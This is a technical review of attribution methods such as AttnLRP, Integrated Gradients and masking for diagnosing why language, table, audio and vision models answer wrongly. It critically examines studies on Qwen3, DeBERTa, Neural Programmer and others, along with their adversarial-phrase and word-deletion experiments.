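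Newer image models are still sensitive to wording. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) reports that harmless rephrasing often changes their answers. *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering* (Shah, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding modifiers to questions consistently lowered the performance of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The prefix experiments also found sensitivity to added words, but this alone doesn't show that a model neglects nouns.

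### Questions about tables

The table model, Neural Programmer, turns a question into a four-step program. In each step it selects an operation, such as taking the first row or the largest value, and a column to apply it to. Running the program on the table gives the answer. The model answered 33.5% of the test questions correctly on WikiTableQuestions, a set of about 22,000 questions about Wikipedia tables. The maps from Mudrakarta and colleagues show how much each word in the question contributed to the choice of an operation.

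For the question "Which nation earned the most gold medals?", the program included the operation "first", which takes the top row. The word "gold" scored +0.98 for this choice, while "most" scored −0.62. The answer was right only because the table listed the countries in order of rank. A reader who checked the map for neglected key words would find nothing wrong with "gold", which has one of the highest scores. The fault is that the model used "gold" to choose "first", which is easier to see in the program than in the map's colours. When Mudrakarta and colleagues ran the model on altered versions of the tables to measure its dependence on row order, its accuracy fell to 23%.

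In "What ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggered the operation "next". Deleting "at" hardly changes the meaning for a human reader, but it changed the operation and turned a right answer into a wrong one. The map therefore correctly showed that an unimportant word had a large influence. But that influence had helped the model answer correctly, so making the model ignore "at" would have caused an error. Deleting all such function words from the questions lowered accuracy from 33.5% to 28.5%. About five in six right answers remained correct, which suggests that most didn't depend on words like "at".

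Adding phrases to the questions lowered accuracy far more. The maps had linked "not" to the operations "next", "last" and "min", and "same" to "next". Mudrakarta and colleagues put these and other trigger words into four phrases that should not affect the answer, such as "if its all the same". Adding "in not a lot of words" after the question lowered accuracy to 10.0%, and adding it before the question lowered it to 20.6%. The model answered only 3.3% of the questions correctly whichever of the four phrases was added, and in either position. For two control phrases without trigger words, "please answer" and "do you know", the figure was 27.1%.

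Milder rewording could also cause an error. In Mudrakarta and colleagues' slides, the model answers "Cuba" to "Which country won the most medals?" and "Argentina" to "Which country won the most number of medals?" Adding "number of" makes the model select the largest value in the bronze column instead of the total column. Both questions contain "medals" and ask for the same thing, so the noun alone can't explain why only one answer is wrong.

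Some choices hardly depended on the question. When Mudrakarta and colleagues gave the model a table and an empty question, it still produced a program, and on average 36.9% of the operations it chose for real questions matched this default. For example, on tables of Olympic medals it tended to choose "prev", which helps to exclude the last row. Excluding that row makes sense if it contains totals, but otherwise it can remove the answer. Such errors come from the column names, so a map that scores only the words of the question can't trace them. Mudrakarta and colleagues traced them by making a second set of maps that scored the column names.

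Neural Programmer was the best model that learned from answers without seeing correct programs, but it got two out of three questions wrong. On the same benchmark, *TabTracer* (2026) reports a score of about 79% for the open model Qwen3-32B answering directly, and *Accurate Table Question Answering with Accessible LLMs* (2026) reports 75.8% for a system built on DeepSeek-V3. The trigger words found in 2018 came from a model that had to pick from a fixed list of operations, so there is no reason to expect the same ones in a general language model.

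### Misleading sentences in a passage

The third model, by Yu and colleagues, answers a question by selecting a stretch of text from a passage. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) had already tested 16 such models by adding a sentence to the passage that resembled an answer to the question but didn't change the correct answer. The models' average F1 score, which measures how much their answers overlap with the correct ones, dropped from 75% to 36%. Jia and Liang use the term overstability for a model's inability to tell a sentence that answers the question from one that only shares words with it.

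Mudrakarta and colleagues used maps to explain why some of these sentences mislead a model and others don't. One question was "Who did Kubiak take the place of after Super Bowl XXIV?", in which "Super" had a low score. The added sentence "After Champ Bowl XXV, Crowton took the place of Jeff Dean" changed the model's answer. This is the study's closest example of an error caused by ignoring a word. "Super" shows that the added sentence concerns a different event, a difference the model apparently missed. But the sentence also has a different number and a different person in place of Kubiak, and either should have been enough to rule it out, so the example doesn't show that more weight on "Super" would have prevented the error.

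In another question, "Where according to gross state product does Victoria rank in Australia?", the word "Australia" had a high attribution score. As the scores would suggest, an added sentence about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand did not mislead the model. When Mudrakarta and colleagues changed "New Zealand" to "Australia", the sentence did mislead it. However, they also moved the sentence to the start of the passage, as they did in three of the five examples of this kind that they list, and the new position could partly explain the different results in those three.

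They then tested the idea on 1,000 pairs of a question and an added sentence. The model had answered all the questions correctly before the sentences were added, and 508 of the sentences misled it. The added sentence failed to mislead the model in 63% of the pairs where it lacked a noun or adjective that had scored highly in the question, and in 40% of the other pairs.

These percentages imply that around 400 of the 1,000 sentences lacked a high-scoring word. Predicting failure for those sentences and success for the rest would have been right about 61% of the time, compared with 51% for always predicting success. The maps therefore help predict when the model will go wrong, but only modestly. Part of this improvement may not depend on the scores, because a sentence that keeps more of the question's nouns looks more like an answer, whichever nouns they are. To test this, the researchers would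 have needed to compare sentences that lacked a high-scoring noun with sentences that lacked a low-scoring one.

A later study got a similar result with another model. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, added up the scores of the proper nouns and numbers in each question and used the total to predict whether the model would withstand all the sentences that Jia and Liang's method had produced for that question. With Integrated Gradients, the prediction was right for 61.6% of the questions, compared with 52.1% for always guessing the more common outcome and 58.3% for using the model's confidence in its original answer. This small advantage may be somewhat overstated, because Ye and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave each method its best result. Their own method, which scores pairs of words instead of single words,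 was right for 70.0%.

Ye and colleagues also describe a case in which the forecast fails. A model was asked whether two films were both documentaries, and it correctly answered "yes". Integrated Gradients gave high scores to both mentions of "documentary" in the passage, so a reader would think that the model had compared the two films. But when Ye and colleagues changed either or both mentions to "romance", the answer was still "yes", so the model had not used the noun in the way the scores suggested.

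### "He", "spoke" and "microphone"

*Doing Good or Doing Right?* (Han and Wang, 2021) examined transformers on COPA, a test of everyday causal reasoning. Each item describes an event and asks which of two alternatives is its cause, or which is its effect. Han and Wang suspected that the models mostly chose the alternative closer in topic to the event, and that their choice depended little on whether the question asked for a cause or an effect.

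One of their experiments supports this without any maps. DeBERTa, the most accurate of the models, got 91.6% of the items right. Han and Wang then set the question type at random, so that about half of the items asked for a cause instead of an effect, or the reverse. Neither alternative is correct for those items. A model that used the question type should choose between them at random, which would leave it with about 71% of the originally correct answers overall. DeBERTa still chose 87.8% of them. These models receive the event and the alternative as two sentences, and the question type is shown by the order of the sentences, not by a noun or any other word.

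To correct this, Han and Wang added a training penalty that pushes the model to give both alternatives equal logits when the sentences are in reverse order. They also wrote a harder test in which one alternative is a real cause of the event and the other a real effect. The penalty raised DeBERTa's accuracy on this test from 72.3% to 86.3%, and its accuracy on the original COPA test rose slightly, to 92.2%.

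Han and Wang illustrate the improvement with one item. The question asks for the cause of the event "The man's voice projected clearly throughout the auditorium", and the alternatives are "He greeted the audience" and "He spoke into the microphone". Both versions of DeBERTa correctly choose the second. Han and Wang masked each word of that alternative in turn and measured how much the log-probability of the right answer changed. For the original DeBERTa, "He" and "spoke" had the highest scores. For the version trained with the penalty, "microphone" scored highest, which they consider closer to human intuition about the cause.

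The map shows an item that both models got right. The original DeBERTa went wrong only when Han and Wang replaced "He greeted the audience" with "Everyone heard him", an effect of the event, and there is no map for that wrong answer. Their other experiments suggest a simpler explanation, that the model largely ignored whether it was looking for a cause and chose "Everyone heard him" because it is close in topic to a voice that carries through an auditorium. Such a model could make the same mistake however much weight it gave to "microphone". It is also debatable whether "spoke" is unimportant, since the man's voice wouldn't have carried if he had said nothing.

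Han and Wang took this item from a single training run, the one of 20 whose accuracy was closest to the average. The penalty changed the model throughout, so training could have caused both the higher score for "microphone" and the correct choice on the new item, without one causing the other. Some language models now get almost every COPA item right, according to *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (2024).

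## Failures of recent language models on standard benchmarks

Unlike the single-task models of 2018, general language models write free text, so an error can begin at any token. Tan and colleagues collected 926 wrong answers from such models on four standard benchmarks. In the cases they could analyse, they used AttnLRP to attribute the first wrong token to earlier tokens. Their most common diagnosis, similar to that of the older studies, was that the model gave too little weight to a word needed for the correct answer.

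| Benchmark | Task | Models | Failures collected | Share kept for analysis | Average input in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | Qwen3-0.6B, 1.7B and 4B | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | Multi-step computer tasks | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Writing short programs | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

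The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. Limited computing power restricted the researchers to models with up to about 8 billion parameters, so their results describe small models.

For every benchmark except GAIA2, they also switched off thinking mode, in which a Qwen3 model writes out its reasoning before answering. To check the effect, they ran 21 IFEval cases with thinking mode on. The labels stayed the same in 16 cases, the wrong token or its alternative changed in four, and one answer never ended.

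### Which failures they could analyse

The study kept only about one failure in five, and its selection method affects what the results mean. The four language models that proposed the first wrong token often disagreed about its exact position. At least two named the same token in 74.3% of IFEval cases, but in only 57.4% for EvalPlus and 56.0% for MATH. Counting proposals within three tokens of each other as agreement raises the figures to between 86.7% and 89.2%. Tan and colleagues rely on this looser measure, and give no figures for GAIA2. That measure hides a real difference, because each position in an answer has its own map, so two proposals three tokens apart would lead to explanations of different decisions.

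Finding a contrast token was harder. The researchers looked through the model's ten highest-ranked tokens for one that would lead to a correct answer. If there was none, they tried the top ten of a larger Qwen3 model, and if that failed too, they came up with one themselves. They found no contrast token for 67.3% of the IFEval failures and 68% of the GAIA2 failures. On EvalPlus they found none for 36.8% of the failures, and another 43.3% had no identifiable first wrong token. The reported exclusions don't quite match the shares in the table above. On IFEval, for example, they would leave 13.5% of the failures, but the table lists 20.8%.

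The analysis covers only errors where substituting a contrast token for one of the model's tokens leads it to the correct answer. This makes the comparison clean, but it mostly excludes errors caused by a lack of knowledge or skill, because a model that finishes correctly after one substitution evidently had most of what the task required. Neglect of a word in the prompt may therefore be more common among the analysed cases than among failures in general.

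Tan and colleagues also tested whether the choice of contrast token affects the map. They tried three more contrast tokens for each of 12 failures. On average, 7.51 of the ten tokens that most supported the wrong answer stayed the same, which they take as a sign that their conclusions are stable. However, the test covers only the red end of the map, and a diagnosis of neglect depends on the tokens that should have been blue.

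### What the maps showed

Tan and colleagues sorted the cases by whether the map showed the fault. When it didn't, they built an attribution graph, which applies the same method between the network's layers. Each node is one token position at one layer, and each link shows how much relevance passes from one node to another. Some failures became clear only in the graph, and others remained unexplained.

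On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the map alone was enough to explain the failure in most cases. In an appendix covering 57 failures from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH, the map gave no clue to the cause in 23 (40%). Tan and colleagues write on their project page that the method reveals meaningful patterns in the majority of cases, but this covers only the cases they kept. If maps explained 60% of all the kept cases, they would explain about one in eight of the failures collected.

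The researchers sorted the failures they could explain into three patterns: the model gave too little weight to relevant tokens, too much weight to irrelevant tokens, or both. Too little weight on relevant tokens was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. In a set of 20 IFEval cases, 70% showed only this pattern, 5% showed only excess weight on irrelevant tokens, and 25% showed both, which is misattention in the full sense. Excess weight on irrelevant tokens contributed more on EvalPlus and GAIA2.

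Many MATH failures remained unexplained even with the graph. In one, Qwen3-0.6B had to calculate 1.0175 to the power of 20, which is about 1.415. After writing "1.4", it ranked the digit "0" above the correct "1". The value doesn't appear in the prompt, so a map of the prompt can at most show which numbers went into the calculation. Tan and colleagues suggest that explaining such errors requires tracing individual neurons, which their graphs don't do because they sum the relevance within each position.

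In another MATH case, the graph showed that most of the preference for the wrong token came from the special marker that opens the text, and very little from the reasoning in the prompt. The researchers interpret this as a bias built into the model. The map doesn't show the marker's contribution, because the maps leave special markers uncoloured. When no words on a map are strongly coloured, the largest contribution may be one the map doesn't show.

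### "Commas" and forbidden words

Tan and colleagues count the word "commas" in the Shakespearean itinerary prompt as neglected in their main text, but as rightly highlighted by AttnLRP in an appendix. In the main text, the word has no blue on Qwen3-0.6B's map. The appendix compares AttnLRP with a gradient method on the same prompt and the same two tokens. The gradient method gives its strongest scores to words like "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while AttnLRP gives more importance to "not allowed" and "commas". The researchers count this difference in AttnLRP's favour.

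Both accounts could be true if "importance" in the appendix means the size of a score regardless of its sign. "Commas" may have a sizeable positive score because the word pushed the model towards writing a comma. The model would then be using the word, but in the wrong direction, and giving it more weight would make the error worse. The score could also be small and only look large next to the gradient method's. Deleting the sentence that forbids commas would help decide between these explanations. If the comma then became less likely, the instruction was making the error more likely.

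In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) compared a model's failures and successes at avoiding forbidden words. He gave Qwen2.5-7B, an older relative of the Qwen3 models, 2,500 prompts that each had one natural answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. He then added an instruction not to use that word and measured how the word's probability changed. The instruction raised the probability in 27% of the cases where the model went on to use the word, and in 13% of the cases where the model avoided it.

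Backfiring therefore explains some of the failures, but more often the instruction lowered the word's probability too little. Among prompts where the word had a probability of at least 0.8 without the instruction, adding the instruction lowered that probability by 0.90 on average when the model complied and by 0.19 when it didn't. Rana notes that part of this gap follows from how he defined failure, since a word has to remain likely for the model to choose it.

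The model's attention weights did not distinguish failures from successes. For the same high-probability prompts, the forbidden word received an average weight of 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. By this measure, the model drew on the forbidden word about as much when it failed as when it succeeded. These results show that a model can break an instruction without overlooking it, but they concern whole words in short answers, so they don't settle what happened with the comma.

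### "(a" in a program

The study's example of too much weight on an irrelevant token comes from EvalPlus. Qwen3-0.6B had to write a function, generate_integers(a, b), that returns the even digits between two numbers in ascending order. After "for num in range", it wrote "(a" instead of the contrast token "(min". One example in the prompt calls the function with 8 and 2. Counting up from 8 to 2 gives an empty range, so the program has to start from the smaller number.

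On the map, "(a" in the function's opening line scores high in favour of the error. It contributes much less on the map of the larger Qwen3-8B. This is consistent with the small model having copied the start of the argument list. Renaming the argument to "x" would test this. If the explanation is right, the small model should then write "range(x".

Calling the token irrelevant is more debatable, because the function cannot work without its first argument and the correct code also uses it, inside "min". A programmer has to notice the example with 8 and 2. If those numbers have low scores, the same error could count as neglect of a relevant token, so the label depends partly on where the reader looks first.

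### "First" and the double angle bracket

In the last example, an IFEval prompt, the model must repeat the request word for word and then give two names for a new tonic, each in double angle brackets. Qwen3-0.6B repeated the request correctly and then wrote "First", but Tan and colleagues think the answer should have started with an opening double angle bracket. The logit difference was 5.25, so the model gave "First" about 190 times the probability of the bracket.

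The bracket in the prompt and the word "brackets" both have substantial scores in favour of the right token, so the map doesn't show the model ignoring them. But "First" has a larger score against that token, and the map doesn't show how it outweighed them.

The attribution graph also shows the order of events across layers. The scores for "First" and the bracket grow at similar rates in the early layers. At layer 16, the magnitude of the bracket's score jumps from 6.72 to 14.0 and overtakes that of "First", because the bracket collects relevance from the earlier words "brackets such as". "First" then makes large contributions to the prediction at layers 18, 20 and 23, and the bracket does so at layers 22 and 24, but the total contribution from "First" is larger.

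This shows where in the network the tokens competed, but not why the model produced "First". The most likely explanation is that the model kept copying the prompt, since "First" is the next word after the part it had repeated. The researchers didn't test the graph by changing the model's activity at those layers. Their choice of contrast token is also questionable, because the prompt specifies the keyword "brand" followed by the name in brackets. Read literally, that makes "brand" the correct first word of the answer.

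### How reliable the labels are

The people who assigned these labels often disagreed at first. Two annotators separately gave the same failure pattern to 38.9% of 18 IFEval cases, 40.0% of 5 MATH cases and 58.3% of 12 EvalPlus cases. Two people assigning patterns at random, in the proportions reported for the 20 IFEval cases, would agree about 55% of the time. On the easier question of whether the map or the graph explained the failure at all, the annotators agreed in 71.4% of 21 IFEval cases, 50.0% of 16 MATH cases and 47.4% of 19 EvalPlus cases.

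After discussing the definitions, the two annotators agreed on the pattern in 83.3% of 24 EvalPlus cases (95% confidence interval 64.1% to 93.3%), and on the outcome in 88.2% of 34. Tan and colleagues use the labels from after the discussion throughout their main text, but report the improved agreement only for EvalPlus. The improvement shows that two people can learn to apply the same rules. A developer who looks at a map without that training is more like the annotators in the first round, who often reached different diagnoses from the same colours.

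The amount of evidence is also unclear, because the number of cases differs between parts of the study. The percentages in the main table imply about 55 IFEval, 51 GAIA2, 37 MATH and 53 EvalPlus cases. The appendix on attribution graphs reportedly covers all the clean failures from three of these benchmarks, but lists only 21 for IFEval, 17 for MATH and 19 for EvalPlus. The IFEval figure may include only the smallest model's failures. The 19 EvalPlus cases from the first labelling round and the 34 from the second add up to 53, so the second round probably used new cases, which would make the improved agreement more convincing. The difference for MATH has no apparent explanation.

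Other researchers can't easily check the labels, because the study's code repository, Microsoft's *Debug-XAI*, contains the analysis software but no data, traces or prompts. An automatic classification would reduce the dependence on human judgement, and Tan and colleagues tried one on the 23 failures that the maps hadn't explained. They grouped the cases once by how relevance built up through the layers, and once by whether it came from the opening marker, other tokens or the final position. The two groupings matched no better than chance.

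### The masking test

Tan and colleagues also tested the maps by ablation. For 60 randomly chosen failures from all four benchmarks, they masked the highest-scoring tokens one after another until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. This worked in every case with AttnLRP, which took 1.7 tokens on average, and with a related form of LRP, which took 2.0. A gradient method took 3.7 and worked in 96.7% of cases.

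The researchers call this the fix rate, but it counts any change away from the wrong token, whether or not the new token is right. If a developer masks "nine" in the museum prompt, the model can no longer copy it and may answer "four", which the test would count as a fix. Masking can also remove information the task requires, such as the first argument of the Python function if that were the top-scoring token.

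The test supports the claim that the highlighted tokens influenced the output. Removing one or two words is a small change to most prompts, and the LRP methods' better results suggest that they rank tokens more accurately than the gradient does. A comparison with randomly chosen tokens would strengthen the evidence, because the figures don't show how often masking any two words would stop the model from predicting the wrong token.

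The ablation experiment doesn't test neglect, the study's most common diagnosis. It masks tokens that pushed the model towards the error, whereas neglected tokens pushed too little away from it. Tan and colleagues propose using the maps to decide which parts of a prompt to rewrite, but to fix a neglected instruction, a developer would have to strengthen words that the experiment never masks.

### Larger models and later stages of training

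To see whether larger models correct these errors for the right reasons, Tan and colleagues gave the IFEval failures of Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. The larger models preferred the right token in most cases. The researchers then divided each text into the instruction (such as the ban on commas), the rest of the request, and the answer so far, and summed the scores in each part. The instruction's total was zero or positive in the smallest model but clearly negative in the larger models, which means that in the larger models the instruction supported the right token. They conclude that the improvement is genuine and not the result of a misleading cue.

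Part of this shift follows from arithmetic. The scores roughly add up to the logit difference, so when a larger model corrects an error, the total has to fall below zero, whatever the reason for the correction. An invented example shows what remains to be explained:

| Part of the text | Small model, wrong | Larger model A, right | Larger model B, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | +0.2 | −2.0 | −0.2 |
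| Rest of the request | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Answer so far | +0.8 | −0.2 | −1.5 |
| Total (logit difference) | +1.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

Both larger models have the same total, but only model A corrects the error mainly through the instruction, so the division of the change among the three parts is more informative than the total. In the real data, all three parts became more negative, so the instruction contributed to the change but was not its only source. The sum is also approximate, because AttnLRP doesn't preserve the total exactly and the researchers leave out the special markers and rescale the scores on each map.

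A fairer test would look for a difference that doesn't follow from the arithmetic. For example, the researchers could take prompts that the small and large models both answer correctly, with similar logit differences, and check whether the instruction still accounts for more of the large model's preference than of the small model's.

The choice of cases also exaggerates the trend, because Qwen3-0.6B got every one of them wrong by a clear margin. Some of those errors will be specific to that model, and almost any other model, even one of the same size, would do better on them. Including prompts that Qwen3-0.6B got right and the larger models got wrong would correct for this.

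The same problem affects the part of the study about training. Tan and colleagues took failures from an early version of Olmo-3-7B-Think, saved after 1,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. They followed these cases through about 11 later versions, up to the end of reinforcement learning. The logit differences fell steadily, and the largest shift in the scores came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. A drop would appear there even without much learning, because the step-1,000 version's accidental errors would disappear in the next version. A second drop, between steps 8,000 and 10,000, is harder to explain this way.

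Both drops came mainly from the rest of the request and the answer so far, while the instruction's scores changed more gradually. If the model had made errors mainly because it neglected the instruction, one would expect the instruction to account for more of the improvement. Tan and colleagues suggest instead that early training makes the model rely less on continuing its own text. They also observe that the scores shift at the same points in training as the logit differences, but this is expected from the arithmetic.

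Individual cases can be less orderly than the averages. To illustrate the effect of model size, the researchers give the total relevance for one MATH problem, averaged over the layers: 0.693 for the 0.6B model, −1.288 for the 1.7B model, 0.168 for the 4B model and −0.036 for the 8B model. The sign changes with each increase in size, so this example shows no steady movement towards the right token.

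### Deleting one word from a causal question

Researchers can't compute these maps for most commercial models because they can't access the internal calculations, but they can still delete words and run the model again. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* with CLadder, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. A typical question describes which things influence which, gives some probabilities, and asks whether one thing makes another more likely.

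GPT-5.2 answered each question 100 times, and then another 100 times for each token deleted. It answered one question correctly every time, but deleting "hard" from "hard-working" reduced its accuracy to about 0%. A second question was nearly identical apart from the variable names, but the model answered it correctly only 8% of the time. Deleting any one of many tokens from this question raised accuracy to nearly 100%.

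This is strong evidence that an irrelevant token can decide the answer, since it rests on repeated runs instead of an estimate, but it doesn't explain why the token has that effect. Deleting "hard" leaves the odd string "-working", so the answer could change because of the disruption and not the lost meaning. Replacing "hard-working" with "diligent" would show which matters. The second question makes disruption seem more likely. If many unrelated deletions each correct an answer, the model probably wasn't misled by any one of those words, and an ablation map that highlighted them would suggest too specific a cause.

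Clarke and colleagues list GPT-5.2 with and without reasoning separately, and they name only the version without reasoning in the deletion experiment. On questions of this type, that version was right 74.9% of the time and the version with reasoning 99.1%. The extreme sensitivity may therefore be much rarer when the model reasons before answering.

Other experiments removed information that the model should need. Across five leading models, removing either the background conditions or the description of what influences what, or both, lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Removing some or all of the probabilities makes the answer impossible to calculate, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

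The models can do this because the question generator leaves patterns in its questions. For example, in questions about whether a treatment raises the chance of an outcome, comparing the first two probabilities almost always gives the right answer. A random forest, a simple statistical model that combines many yes-or-no rules, reached 86.8% accuracy from surface features such as the order of the numbers and whether certain phrases appear. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the language models probably learned such patterns from CLadder questions in their training data.

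That explanation is plausible but incomplete. On CounterBench, a similar set of questions from another source, the commercial models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, which is no better than guessing. The random forest scored 79.1% there after training only on CLadder. If the language models had learned the same patterns, those patterns should have helped them on CounterBench too, and Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the models must be relying on something else.

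The models seem to have made little use of the causal description, yet most of their answers were right. A map that showed little use of the description on a wrong answer would probably show the same on many right answers, so it could not by itself explain the error. Comparing the maps of right and wrong answers to similar questions would reveal this, but Tan and colleagues mapped only failures.

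### Replacing nouns that should not matter

Another way to test whether models rely on unimportant words is to replace them and see whether accuracy falls. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Generalization*, did this with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They told GPT-4o mini to replace nouns, such as the names of people and animals, while preserving the mathematics. All seven models they tested did worse on the new versions. GPT-4o fell from 86.7% to 79.5%, Qwen2.5-72B from 92.3% to 81.9%, and Llama 3.1-8B, which had the smallest drop, from 54.7% to 51.7%.

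Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell more when the replacement nouns were stranger. The model solved 83.5% of the original problems, 82.0% when the new nouns were close in meaning to the old ones, 78.1% when they were less close, and 70.7% when they were fantastical, such as "alien gemstone" for "apple". Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that models rely on superficial features of a problem.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of replacing nouns. At the middle level, the instructions for GPT-4o mini also told it to replace verbs, and at the highest level to replace as many words as possible. Some nouns also carry mathematical information. A problem that depends on the number of days in a "week" has a different answer, or none, if that word changes. The researchers had people check a sample of the answer options they lengthened for another experiment, but they report no such check for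 the replaced nouns, so some of the lost accuracy could come from faulty problems.

More controlled changes have smaller effects on a newer model. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 problems from GSM-Symbolic, which uses templates to change the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, so the correct answer is known. When the model reasoned step by step, its accuracy fell from 97.9% on the original problems to 96.6% on the changed ones. It got 18 problems wrong after solving the originals, and solved 5 after getting the originals wrong. The changed names may not have caused the drop, because the numbers changed at the same time.

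*MGSM-Pro* (2026) tests the effects of changing names and numbers separately, using math word problems in several languages. Changing only the names lowered accuracy slightly, while changing the numbers lowered it much more, especially when the problems also contained irrelevant information. For these problems, an unfamiliar name is therefore a less likely cause of a wrong answer than new numbers or irrelevant information.

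## Wrong answers in which the key tokens were used

Tan and colleagues most often concluded that the model had given relevant tokens too little weight, but they had no maps of right answers to compare with. Researchers who compared right and wrong answers have mostly found that the models used the relevant part of the input in both.

### Comparing errors with right answers

Suppose a developer maps 100 wrong answers and finds the key noun almost white in 70 of them. If the noun is also almost white in 20 of 100 right answers, an almost white noun multiplies the odds of an error by 3.5. If it is almost white in 65 of the right answers, the factor is less than 1.1, and an almost white noun is hardly a warning sign. The developer can't tell which case applies without mapping the right answers.

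Attribution maps can miss the key tokens even when the model answers correctly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes cases in which a model correctly copied its answer from a passage, yet none of the five highest-scoring tokens matched the answer. Generic words or tokens from the question scored highly instead. If the answers had been wrong, a reader could easily have blamed those words. The examples illustrate ways maps fail, so they don't show how often this happens.

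To compare wrong answers fairly with right ones, the researcher has to choose a plausible wrong alternative for each right answer, such as the model's second choice, since a right answer has no wrong token to explain. With many methods, the raw scores will then differ because they add up to roughly the logit difference, which is negative for a right answer. It is better to compare a measure that depends less directly on the outcome, such as the share of all attribution that falls on the key tokens. The two groups of prompts should also be similar in length and difficulty.

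The model may be ignoring the noun even if the maps look the same. Suppose the model in the museum example always copies the last number in the list. It answers "nine" to both questions, which is right for the coins but wrong for the clocks. The noun in the question is white on both maps, and ignoring it is part of the reason for the error. The error also depends on the clocks not being last in the list, which the noun's score can't show. Researchers therefore also need to know whether the key tokens receive more attribution than they would by chance. If they do in both groups, the model probably used them in both.

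### Chains of facts in a diffusion language model

Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, made this comparison for text tokens in a diffusion language model, which starts from a row of masked positions and fills them in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. They adapted Integrated Gradients to this process, using a masked prompt as the baseline. They applied it to DiffuGPT-M, a small model with about 355 million parameters, after training it on a set of logic puzzles called ProsQA.

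In each puzzle, the model is given facts of the form "Every jelpus is a tumpus" and told which of these invented categories a character belongs to. It must then choose which of two other categories the character also belongs to. A chain of two to five facts leads to the right option, and the remaining facts are distractors. Aswal and Hudelot wanted to know whether the model fails because it uses the distractors.

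They used whole sentences as the target and the contrast. If the right answer is "Rex is a rompus" and the wrong option is "lempus", the contrast is "Rex is a lempus". A token's score is its attribution towards the right sentence minus its attribution towards the wrong one, so a positive score means the token supports the right answer. This is the reverse of the convention on the museum map.

The main measure is path precision:

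path precision = (sum of positive scores on the correct chain) / (sum of positive scores on all facts)

A longer chain would get a larger share of the positive attribution even if the scores were random, so Aswal and Hudelot subtract the chain's share of the fact tokens. For example, if a chain has 20% of the fact tokens and 35% of the positive attribution, the result is +0.15.

The average was +0.150 for right answers and +0.138 for wrong ones, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.53). Both averages are well above the values for random sets of facts of the same size, which averaged −0.020 on the right answers and were below +0.075 in 95% of cases. The model seems to have used the correct chain whether or not it answered correctly.

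The mean absolute attribution score on the fact tokens was 3.55 for right answers and 4.13 for wrong ones. The difference was not statistically significant overall (p = 0.12), though it was for two-fact chains and at five of the 11 generation steps that Aswal and Hudelot examined. The higher scores for wrong answers are evidence against neglect of the facts, but the evidence is weak because there were so many comparisons.

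The answers themselves give a better idea of what went wrong. In the puzzle about Rex, the model wrote a chain leading from "jelp" through "tumpus" and "wump" to "lempus", and concluded that Rex is "a real lempus". The puzzle's facts lead only to "rompus", so at least one link in the model's chain must be false. Across the failures, attribution was higher on the facts the model cited than on the others. In the 42 cases where the cited chain differed from the correct one, attribution scores did not differ significantly between the two chains (p = 0.52). These results are consistent with the model finding relevant facts but joining them incorrectly.

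It isn't entirely clear what path precision measures in the failures. The formula counts support for the right option, but Aswal and Hudelot also describe reversing the signs in failures, so that positive scores support the option the model chose. They don't specify which version they used for this comparison. If they reversed the signs, the result would mean that the correct chain helped push the model towards the wrong answer. Otherwise, it would mean that the correct chain supplied much of the support for the right answer but this support was too weak, which is close to a diagnosis of underweighting.

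The sample is also small, with 286 right answers and 69 wrong ones. The researchers report that a randomly chosen right answer had higher path precision than a randomly chosen wrong one 52.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. With so few wrong answers, the true figure could plausibly be as high as 60%, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

They also left out 145 of the 500 answers because these named the wrong character or a category that the question hadn't offered. These answers are also failures, and perhaps the ones in which the model was most likely to have lost track of a key noun. The conclusion therefore applies only to wrong choices between the two options.

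### Sounds that models located but misjudged

Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, made a larger comparison with five models that answer questions about recordings. They scored segments of sound instead of text tokens. Each ten-second clip combines recorded sounds at known times, and each yes-or-no question is about whether a sound occurs, how often it occurs, or the order of two sounds. They silenced half-second windows in varying orders and averaged each window's effect on the model's preference between "yes" and "no", much as in the Shapley–Shubik method.

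The paper calls an answer grounded if the sound in question receives more attribution per second than the clip as a whole. The table shows how often answers were grounded.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered clips | Grounded, all answers | Grounded, wrong answers | Grounded, but sign favours the wrong answer (share of all answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo Next | 55.0% | 73.1% | 71.2% | 38.6% |
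| Audio Flamingo 3 | 63.0% | 71.6% | 66.6% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 67.8% | 73.1% | 72.2% | 31.7% |
| Kimi-Audio | 69.3% | 69.1% | 67.2% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 78.4% | 72.4% | 72.5% | 23.6% |

Between 66.6% and 72.5% of the wrong answers were grounded, which Morais and colleagues take as evidence that the models usually locate the right sound and then misinterpret it. The share among all answers was only slightly higher, at 69.1% to 73.1%, and the gap reached five percentage points only for Audio Flamingo 3. Knowing whether an answer was grounded therefore helps little in predicting whether it was right.

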